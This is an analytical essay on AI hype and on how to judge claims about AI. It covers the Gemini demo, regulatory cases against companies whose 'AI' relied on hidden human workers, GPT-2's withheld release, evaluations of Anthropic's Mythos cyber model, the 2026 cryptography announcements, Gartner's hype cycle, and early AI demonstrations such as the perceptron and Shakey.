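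Forecasts that give probabilities are also testable, but usually only in groups. In 2011 Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and neither outcome would prove him wrong. But if someone makes ten unrelated predictions with 90% confidence and only five come true, bad luck is a very poor explanation, because a forecaster whose confidence was justified would do that badly less than once in 500 times. Legg gave the same estimate again in 2023, which counts against the idea that the predicted date of AGI always recedes.

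Belsunces Gonçalves says that changes in AGI forecasts often reflect funding cycles and competition. That is plausible, but he doesn't test it by comparing the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds. He also writes that AGI is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but elsewhere he calls its feasibility controversial. If AGI is feasible, some of what he calls fiction is an uncertain forecast.

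The political part of the account fits some people better than others. He describes cyberlibertarians as people who reject democratic regulation, and he includes Eliezer Yudkowsky among them. Yet he also cites a 2023 article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down the development of more powerful AI. Someone who wants governments to ban a technology is not trying to keep it free of government control, even if they may be wrong about the danger.

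The deep hype account best fits the grandest promises, such as Demis Hassabis's talk of colonising the galaxy, which nobody will be able to check for a very long time. It is a weaker fit for claims about what AI systems will do within a year or two.

### The Gemini video

Google launched its AI model Gemini in December 2023 with a six-minute video. In it, a person draws, moves objects around and makes hand gestures while a voice responds immediately. When the person makes a fist, then a flat palm, then holds out two fingers, the voice says that the person is playing rock, paper, scissors.

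Google told Bloomberg that its staff had made the demonstration by giving Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts, rather than video and speech, and someone read parts of the exchange aloud afterwards. According to a Google blog post for developers, the staff had shown Gemini pictures of the three gestures together and asked what was going on, hinting that it was a game. Recognising the game from three chosen pictures and a hint is much easier than noticing it in a live video.

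In the description under the video, Google mentioned that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the prompts were different. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, defended the video as an illustration of what developers could build, and said that the prompts and outputs were real. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 5% the day after the launch, although investors were also reacting to Gemini's test scores.

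By 2025 Google had an app that let people talk to Gemini about what their phone's camera was showing. The video therefore gave a reasonable idea of a future product, though it misrepresented the existing one. A customer who chose Gemini in 2023 because of the video would have waited more than a year for the feature.

### When the AI is a person

US regulators have taken action against companies for much larger gaps between their claims and their products. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers.

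| Company | What it told people | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions, investment advisers | They used AI in ways that improved their advice | They did not have the AI capabilities they advertised | SEC fines of $225,000 and $175,000, March 2024 |
| Presto Automation, restaurant technology | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed help from workers abroad | SEC order without a fine, January 2025 |
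| DoNotPay, legal services | It offered "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a lawyer | $193,000 payment to the FTC, February 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed users' purchases | Workers in the Philippines completed them, and the automation rate was effectively zero | Fraud charges against the founder, April 2025 |
| Workado, AI-text detection | Its detector was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | FTC order to stop making unsupported claims, August 2025 |

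The Nate case involved the most money. Prosecutors said that its founder, Albert Saniger, had raised more than $40 million from investors. Like a robot with a hidden operator, Nate and Presto relied on people whose work was out of sight, Nate for office work and Presto in restaurants. Customers received their shoes and hamburgers, so they had no reason to suspect anything, but investors were misled about the cost of growing. A company whose software fills in the forms can serve a million more customers cheaply, without the continual hiring that a call centre requires.

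Except in the Nate case, the penalties were small enough that a company might treat them as a cost of advertising. Presto paid no fine because its finances were poor and it cooperated. But a public finding against a company can also scare off future investors, which may be a stronger deterrent than a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars.

All five cases concern claims about what a product could already do. Predictions carry much less legal risk. A 1995 US law protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings, and it is hard to prove that someone didn't believe their own forecast. A company can therefore get into legal trouble for saying that its AI takes drive-through orders today, but hardly ever for saying that its AI will transform the economy by 2035. This gives companies a legal reason to prefer the kind of promise that Belsunces Gonçalves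 describes.

### Criticism that spreads the hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularised the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerations in order to condemn them. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw repeats an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds accepts the sales pitch and adds only that this power is bad. A more useful critic would ask how many extra sales the advertisements produce.

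Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea of criti-hype to warnings that AI could destroy humanity, because these warnings also imply that the technology is very powerful. Vinsel also thinks criti-hype wastes critics' time. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of his 2024 essay, critical researchers often study new technologies that hardly anyone uses yet and neglect those doing harm now.

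Criti-hype is only hype if the company's claim exceeds the evidence. A critic who says that AI could put mathematicians out of work may be repeating what AI companies say, but can also point to proofs that anyone can check. Vinsel's argument is a good reason to check whether a critic has evidence other than the company's word, but not to assume that the critic has none.

Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, object to answering AI companies by calling their claims hype or their warnings advertising. They point out that people have had visas revoked because AI tools flagged something they said. Such a tool can ruin someone's life whether or not it works as well as its maker claims, so showing that the maker exaggerated doesn't deal with the harm.

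### GPT-2, the model that was "too dangerous"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. Its best-known sample, which OpenAI said had taken ten tries, was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full one for fear that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and some AI researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

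OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the secrecy had lost most of its purpose, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy in August, which they said took about $50,000 of computing to train. Readers in a study also rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the next-largest version's, at 6.9 against 6.7 on a ten-point scale.

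The announcement certainly helped make OpenAI famous. The company set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But OpenAI could have wanted publicity and also worried about misuse, and it didn't know in February how people would use the model. Holding it back for nine months did the public little harm, because almost nobody needed GPT-2. The announcement's weakness was its evidence. OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 could write fluently, but had not measured whether it would make spam or propaganda cheaper or more effective.

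### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026 about a model with much more obvious dangers. It said Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

Many people were suspicious of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes someone who thought the announcement seemed overhyped and complained that "you can't evaluate it yourself". Marcus adds that AI doesn't have to be AGI to cause harm. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about the model, later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that there was about an even chance people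 had overstated its abilities.

Some outsiders could test the model, however, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. It did significantly better than earlier models on simulated multi-stage attacks. But, as Quinn reported, AISI could not determine whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

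Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, brings together the public evidence as of June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The report separates finding software flaws from exploiting them, two skills that the announcement had mentioned together. Finding a flaw means noticing, for example, that a program writes past the end of its memory. Exploiting it means working out an input that uses the flaw to take over the computer.

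For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one scale and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Sceptics had said that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI explains that they got that impression because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and because both models were already close to the maximum score on several older tests. Some of the scores came from Anthropic, so the estimate is not completely independent.

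The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and an older model might also have found many of those flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

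Anthropic was therefore right that one of the two skills had improved greatly, but may have exaggerated the improvement in the other. Epoch AI concludes that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that companies would have to repair flaws much faster if everyone had access to these abilities. A delay is useful because a company has to repair every computer it runs, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. But the delay can't be long, because other developers would have reached the same level in about seven months even if they had only kept up with the earlier trend.

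### The cryptography announcements

In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI was about to break the encryption that protects the internet. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability* that researchers had organised in response. Over the next week, the public heard about two sets of results and often confused them.

Anthropic published one set of results on 30 November, two weeks after showing them to several outside cryptographers. They included an attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group explains in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need a large quantum computer and, against the current US standards, vastly more computation than previously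 known attacks. The result matters because making the keys longer would increase security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods.

The next day Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, called the affair "scaremongering based on rumours". He was right that the published attack broke nothing that people use. But on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told it about other discoveries that affected encryption in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

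On 3 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery of a new threat to encryption. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't name the algorithms or say who made the discovery. He said there was no immediate threat, and his agency kept its existing deadlines, which give the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

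On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the US government, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

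People guessed at what they hadn't been told. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged, cybersecurity stocks soared, and a US official felt the need to say that people didn't have to hoard food. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Johnson took the companies' joint statement to suggest that AI was not close to completely breaking any modern encryption, but the companies hadn't said that. "No immediate threat" could describe a slight weakness, or one that will let someone break a widely used code in two years.

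### How outsiders can judge a withheld result

Secrecy about a dangerous result is justified when publishing would help attackers more than defenders and defenders can use the extra time. Both conditions plausibly hold for the cryptographic weaknesses. Even naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look, and companies need months or years to replace encryption. The conditions fitted GPT-2 less well, because nine months was not enough time to make the public less willing to believe fake news.

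A company can still use justified secrecy for publicity, so the best evidence comes from people who don't profit from the claim. AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. Britain's cybersecurity agency called the cryptographic discovery valid, but it had learned of the discovery from the NSA through classified channels, and Whitehouse didn't explain how his agency had checked it. The public therefore has good reason to believe that the weaknesses exist but knows very little about how serious they are.

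Companies can sometimes prove an ability without revealing the method. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number. If a company claimed it could break RSA, an outsider could choose two secret primes and send only their product. If the company sent back the primes, anyone could multiply them to check. The test would still reveal which system was weak, and it wouldn't work for every discovery, because a method that made an attack a million times cheaper might still leave it too expensive to demonstrate.

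Anthropic's results from July show how much easier it is to check a claim when the work behind it is published. A day after Anthropic published two attacks found with a Mythos model, one of them on a proposed signature system called HAWK, Green (2026) discussed them in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*. Other cryptographers could read the attack on HAWK, and HAWK's designers withdrew the system.

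Commercial interest is a reason to want more evidence, but it doesn't make a claim false. Suppose a company would announce a dangerous ability 90% of the time if it had one, and 60% of the time if it didn't. Someone who put the chance that the company had the ability at 50% before the announcement should raise it to 60% afterwards. The company's motive weakens the evidence, but the announcement still makes the claim slightly more likely. Walsh treated the motive as if it settled whether the claim was true, a day before the NSA's announcement.

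Actions that companies take at their own expense are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Outsiders will be able to check part of this move, because web browsers and websites have to agree openly on an encryption method before using it.

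## Do new technologies follow a hype cycle?

People who follow technology often expect excitement about an invention to collapse, then recover once the invention proves useful. The best-known version of this idea is the hype cycle, a curve that the business research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. BigDATAwire (2025), a trade news site, reported in August that generative AI, which writes text and makes pictures, was in Gartner's "Trough of Disillusionment". This would be a sign that AI was failing, or that it would soon recover, only if technologies really do move along the curve.

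### How Gartner draws the curve

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a guide to the firm's own method, describe five phases.

| Phase | What typically happens |
|---|---|
| Technology Trigger | A breakthrough, public demonstration or press release attracts attention, but only prototypes exist |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | Start-ups multiply, and the first products begin to show their faults |
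| Trough of Disillusionment | Trials fail in public, the media lose interest, and suppliers merge or close |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Companies learn where the technology helps, and suppliers release better versions |
| Plateau of Productivity | Mainstream adoption begins, at about 30% of the target audience |

In 2003, the vertical axis of Gartner's hype cycle chart showed visibility and the horizontal axis showed maturity. Gartner now describes the vertical axis as expectations and the horizontal axis as the innovation's proven value over time. Visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions. For example, if a household robot injured someone, it would become more visible, but people would expect less of it.

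Gartner's analysts agree on where to put each technology. They rely mainly on the amount of hype early in the cycle and give more weight to performance and adoption later. The same technology can be at different stages in different uses. In 2003, Linden and Fenn thought speech recognition might be on the slope in call centres but still in the trough on desktop computers. Gartner now produces more than 130 of these charts a year, covering over 1,900 innovations, according to *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*.

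### Two curves added together

Researchers commonly explain the shape of the hype cycle as the sum of a short burst of attention and an S-curve of technical maturity, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), which applies the idea to an earlier generation of software agents, notes that researchers have only sketched how the two curves interact.

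A formula with invented numbers shows why the interaction matters. Let t be the number of years since the trigger and m the year in which the technology is halfway to maturity:

attention = 60·e^(−(t − 2)²/2) + 50 ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − m))).

If the technology matures late (m = 8), attention reaches 60 in year 2, falls to 3 in year 5 and climbs to 49 by year 12. This is the classic hype cycle. If it matures early (m = 2), attention peaks at about 86 and then settles near 50, barely dipping below that level. If it never matures, the second term disappears and attention falls to zero and stays there.

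So the sum has a deep trough followed by a recovery only if the technology matures late. A company deciding whether to wait for a disappointing technology needs to know if and when the technology will mature, and the company can't infer that from the curve's shape.

### How many technologies complete the cycle?

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) tracked technologies through decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts. Perhaps a fifth went from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. About six in ten of those that fell into the cycle's trough did not rise again.

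Together, the two estimates imply that about half of the technologies fell into the trough. If the four in ten that recovered make up a fifth of the total, then 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 50%, must have fallen in. About 30% of the total got stuck there, and the other half never had a slump, whether they succeeded or not. (This assumes that both estimates cover the same technologies and that every technology that recovered went on to widespread adoption.)

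According to The Economist, cloud computing, social media and solar power grew without a general bust, while Web3 and home 3D printers went from boom to bust and had not come back. Railways and the internet followed the full hype cycle. Investors lost fortunes in both, but the tracks and fibre-optic cables they had paid for remained useful.

The six-in-ten figure probably includes some technologies that were just slow to be adopted. In 2003, Linden and Fenn listed video on demand among the technologies that worked but had too few interested users, but streaming became commonplace within about a decade.

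The Economist extended work by the investor Michael Mullany, who had read every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". Mullany's article, republished by Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), also looks back at the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising code, had since become ubiquitous, and "emergent computing" had vanished. Speech recognition had looked nearly finished in 1995 but took decades longer.

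Academic tests have also raised doubts. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the theory behind the curve and combined Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009. Seven years is too short to see many complete cycles. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for evidence of the cycle and found "incongruences". They suggested keeping the idea that expectations can rise, fall and recover, but not necessarily Gartner's model of it.

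Another approach is to study a few technologies closely. In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the patterns of hype varied a lot. Three cases are too few to show how common the standard shape is, but they show that disappointment can differ between fields.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) cites a 2020 analysis by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies as showing that most went through all five stages. That is hard to reconcile with The Economist's figure of one in five. The results may differ partly because there is no agreed way to measure whether a technology has passed through a stage.

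### A shape that fits almost anything

The most basic objection to the hype cycle is that it isn't based on a measurement. Its vertical axis has no units, so an outsider can't check whether a technology belongs at the peak or halfway down. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that this is "vibe-based data".

Gartner's charts also can't show a technology that departs from the curve, because every technology is plotted on it. If interest in a technology grew steadily for ten years, an analyst would still have to place it somewhere on a line with a peak and a trough. Researchers can use the charts to detect technologies that disappear or skip a phase, but they can't use them to check the rest of the curve's shape.

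Memory also introduces bias, because people who think of important technologies usually think of those that survived. Early disappointment makes a good story when the ending is happy, which is why Mullany compares the hype cycle to a hero's journey. Technologies that sank into the trough and stayed there are harder to remember. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* concedes that a technology sometimes hits the trough and "never comes out".

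The hype cycle model allows for so many exceptions that little could contradict it. Linden and Fenn write that most technologies will "inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, but they also name several kinds that don't. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip both the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, keep alternating between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghosts" linger in the trough, and others become "extinct". These categories are useful for describing what can happen, but an analyst can usually tell which one applies only afterwards.

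The timing is just as flexible. Gartner now says technologies often take three to five years to move through the cycle, while Linden and Fenn gave a range of two years to two decades. Gartner analyst Mark Raskino told The Irish Times, in *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, that cycles can last 10 to 30 years. Under the longer estimates, a technology that has disappointed its users for a decade could still be following the cycle.

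Truong's own study shows how easily someone can see a hype cycle in noisy data. He used software to score the sentiment of tweets about generative AI from −1 to 1 over the first 100 days after ChatGPT's release. The average peaked at about 0.37 around day 30, fell to about 0.24 a month later and settled near 0.27. Truong interprets this as a hype cycle and treats the 0.03 recovery as both the slope of enlightenment and the plateau of productivity.

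By that reading, generative AI was approaching its plateau in March 2023, but Gartner placed it just past the peak 17 months later. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that sceptical newcomers were joining the discussion of ChatGPT during much of the same period, which may be a simpler explanation for the fall in sentiment.

### The defence as a rule of thumb

Gartner mainly offers the curve as advice for managers. Linden and Fenn say a company shouldn't buy a technology just because it is fashionable, or dismiss one just because early hopes were too high. They call the curve an educational tool and recommend choosing what to buy with other methods, such as scorecards that rate technologies against each other.

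This is a reasonable defence, because the advice would be sound even if hardly any technology followed the full curve. A manager who knows that excitement often runs ahead of usefulness will ask a supplier for better evidence than a demonstration. But the curve can also lead a manager to assume that a technology in the trough will recover, which is wrong more often than not if The Economist's estimate is roughly right.

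### The AAAI report on perception and reality

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. Its chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by Brooks, concludes that hype about AI has followed Gartner's general pattern. The chapter points to repeated rounds of hype since a 1956 workshop gave the field its name, some of which ended in AI winters. It argues that all hype bubbles eventually burst because hype, by its nature, goes beyond reality. It also cites Gartner's November 2024 estimate that generative AI had just passed its peak of hype.

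Enthusiasm for AI has risen and fallen several times, but this history doesn't show that AI follows Gartner's hype cycle. Gartner's standard curve has one main peak and ends in a plateau, whereas Linden and Fenn use the term "phoenix" for a technology that goes through repeated booms and busts. Hype can also end without a burst if the technology improves enough to justify the expectations. Gartner's placement of AI on its curve isn't evidence that AI follows the curve, because placing it there assumes that it does.

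The chapter also cites a 2017 study of 30 years of public discussion of AI, which found that press coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, even though the period included the AI winter of the late 1980s. Funding can therefore collapse without newspapers turning against a technology, so it is important to say whose expectations the curve describes.

AAAI also surveyed researchers and other members of the field. About 36% of the respondents chose to answer the questions on hype. Of these, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's abilities matches reality, including 32% who strongly disagreed. When asked how the mismatch was hindering research, 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research, 12% said that theoretical work was suffering, and 4% said that fewer students were interested in academic research.

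Brooks warns that the respondents selected themselves, so people annoyed by hype may be overrepresented. The first statement was also ambiguous, since someone who thought the public was underestimating AI would have disagreed with it too. The second question assumed that a mismatch existed and was doing harm. The answers are good evidence that many researchers were unhappy with how people talked about AI, but not that expectations were about to collapse.

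The respondents liked the idea of checking claims. A community effort to fact-check statements about AI had 78% support, and a majority also wanted a public record of predictions that experts would regularly test for accuracy. (The chapter gives 59% support for that record, but its own breakdown of 40% agreeing and 29% strongly agreeing adds up to 69%.)

### Generative AI in the trough

Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's chart of emerging technologies in 2020. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reports that by August 2024 generative AI was sliding from the peak towards the trough. The Economist's article from the same month describes what looked like the start of a bust. Shares in Western AI companies had fallen 10% from the previous month's high, and only 5.1% of US companies were using AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier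 that year.

A year later, Gartner's AI chart had generative AI in the trough, while Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the peak. Gartner had also dropped generative AI from its separate chart of emerging technologies. AGI was still on that chart but had moved backwards, according to BigDATAwire, and Gartner still expected it to take more than ten years. A backward move can reflect a change in the analysts' judgement, but not a stage in a technology's progress.

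According to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, AI agents were still at the peak of the cycle in 2026. In a Gartner survey, 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. That is more adoption than the firm's older description of the cycle would predict, since it says that hardly anyone has adopted a technology at its peak and that often less than 5% of the market has by the start of a later stage, the "slope of enlightenment". Gartner adds that most of these deployments were narrow, so the 17% figure may overstate how much companies relied on agents.

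In *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), Gartner rates large language models as the most mature technology on the chart and expects chatbot-style assistants to reach the plateau soon. The journalist Chi-gyu Hwang reports that none of the chart's 30 technologies had reached it yet. Judging by the share of heavy users in the Annenberg survey, adults under 30 may already be past the 30% mark at which Gartner's plateau typically begins. But Gartner mostly advises companies, which can be slower to adopt a tool than their employees.

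Many companies have been disappointed. In April, Gartner (2026) published a survey of 782 managers responsible for their companies' computer systems. They said 28% of AI uses in their area fully succeeded and met expectations for financial return, while 20% failed outright. The remaining 52% fell in between.

Spending is evidence against a general slump. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast that the worldwide market for AI platforms and models would grow by 63% in 2026. The media haven't lost interest either, as the coverage of the Riemann proof showed. Generative AI therefore has the failed projects that Linden and Fenn listed as a sign of a trough, but not the fading attention they also listed.

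By October, Gartner (2026) was describing the main concerns about generative AI as reliability and return on investment, rather than what the models could do. The claim that generative AI is in the trough is therefore mostly about business projects. It is poor evidence that the models have stopped improving or that AGI is further away, because a company can waste money on an AI system that solves hard mathematical problems.

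### What would count against the cycle?

Observers could use AI agents to test the hype cycle model before anyone knows the result. They could choose a measure of expectations now, such as investment in companies that make agents or the share of organisations planning to use them, and decide how large a fall would count as a trough. If more than 30% of organisations came to rely on agents without such a fall, agents would have skipped the trough.

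Cancelled projects alone wouldn't count as a slump. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, but they could start new ones even faster. If a company cancelled 40 of its 100 projects and started 80 new ones, it would have 140.

One exception wouldn't refute the claim that most technologies follow the full hype cycle. A fairer test would follow every technology that Gartner placed at the peak in a given year and count how many slumped and then reached widespread use within a fixed period, such as 15 years. If fewer than half did, the claim would be false for that group. The Economist's estimate of a fifth suggests that the claim would fail this test.

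## What became of earlier AI announcements?

Researchers and companies have announced advances in AI since the 1950s. In the best-known cases, the demonstrations were usually genuine. Later machines did much of what the promoters had promised, but often decades late and by a different method.

### Russian into English, 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer translating Russian. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences the organisers had chosen beforehand, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reports that the program used six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. One rule changed the word order, so that the Russian for "general major" came out as "major general".

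The newspapers reported these limits. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, also warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he forecast that machines might be translating several languages in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years". The New York Times wrote that there was no foreseeable limit to the number of words the computer could store.

Storing more words was easier than choosing the right translation for each, because many words have several meanings and a larger vocabulary includes more of them. A sentence with 15 words that each have two possible translations can be translated in 2^15, or 32,768, ways. Ten years later, one program translated a Russian word in a list of seeds that had flown in space as "onion/bow", because the word can mean either.

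*Language and Machines* (1966) was written by ALPAC, a committee that US government agencies had asked to review machine translation. ALPAC found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human editing, and that none was about to. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project had also needed editors, and its edited translations took longer to produce and cost more than ordinary ones. People who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. ALPAC mentioned that machines had done excellent work on "simple or selected text", but thought this had no practical significance.

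The committee also doubted that anyone needed the machines. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. The whole government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, so even a perfect machine could not have saved much.

Pangeanic, a translation company, says the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years. But Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* soon afterwards that the agencies had already been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending up to $3 million a year on basic research into computers and language. He wanted large projects because small experiments with "miniature models of language" had been deceptive.

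Free translation on the web arrived in 1997 with Babel Fish, 38 years after the later of Dostert's predicted dates. Its translations were rough, and it still relied on hand-written rules. Fluent translation became common from about 2016, when Google switched to neural networks that learn from existing translations.

### The perceptron, 1958

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Reporters watched a simulation on an IBM computer learn to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty tries. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Rosenblatt's claim in the New York Times that the perceptron would be "the first device to think as the human brain". The newspaper added that the Navy expected such machines to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce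 themselves and be conscious, and that later versions would recognise people and translate speech.

A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. After a wrong output, it changes the weights slightly. This is enough to learn to tell left from right, but a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can't learn to output "yes" only when exactly one of two lights is on. When both lights are off, the total is 0 and the output must be "no", so the threshold θ must be at least 0. Each light alone must produce a "yes", so the weights w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than θ. Their sum is then also greater than θ, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both lights are on.

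Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits of this kind in a 1969 book, and interest in neural networks faded. Networks with more layers don't have this limit, but researchers had no widely used way of training them until the 1980s. US banks then began using neural networks to read cheques. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won a contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet had about 650,000 artificial neurons, while Rosenblatt's machine had about 1,000. Face recognition and speech translation became ordinary phone features during the 2010s.

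### Shakey, 1970

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a camera on top, that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, describes a researcher typing an order for it to push a block off a platform. Shakey had no arm and could not climb onto the platform, so it found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up and nudged the block off. Darrach got "gooseflesh" when he decided that the robot was thinking the same thing he was.

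The demonstration was impressive because nobody had given Shakey the list of steps. Its planning program, STRIPS, compared the goal with its stored information about the rooms, looked for an action that would reduce the difference, and then did the same for whatever that action required. To push the block, the robot had to be on the platform, and to get there it needed a ramp in the right place, so it moved the ramp first.

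In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), two of the robot's builders explain how much they had simplified its surroundings. It worked in half a dozen rooms containing large blocks, which they had painted so that the camera could pick out the edges. Darrach describes the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, a speed at which it would have covered a kilometre in less than ten minutes. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, remembers it as slow and doubts that it travelled a kilometre in its whole working life.

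Darrach wrote that Shakey could work in warehouses and on assembly lines "with very little change", and that a chess program would probably beat the masters in four or five years. He also quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

The project's funders moved on to other kinds of AI, but some of its software lasted. Shakey's builders invented A*, a method for finding the shortest route. For each place the robot could go next, A* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, then explores the place with the lowest total first. Programmers still use it in video games and navigation. Robots that carry goods around specially prepared warehouses became common in the 2010s, but no robot can yet do odd jobs reliably in whatever building it is put in.

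### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

An expert system applies rules that programmers have collected by interviewing experts. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to turn customers' orders into complete lists of parts. A rule might, for example, add a cable to an order that included a disk drive but no cable for it. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that XCON started with 480 rules, and that DEC said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

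XCON did practical work every day, but promoters promised much more. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and the US, British and European authorities started their own programmes.

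Japan's engineers built fast computers for running logical rules, but by their 1992 deadline they had not produced a machine that could hold a conversation. Chatbots that can discuss almost anything reached the public about thirty years later. They learned from huge amounts of text instead of relying on rules written by experts.

### Deep Blue, 1997

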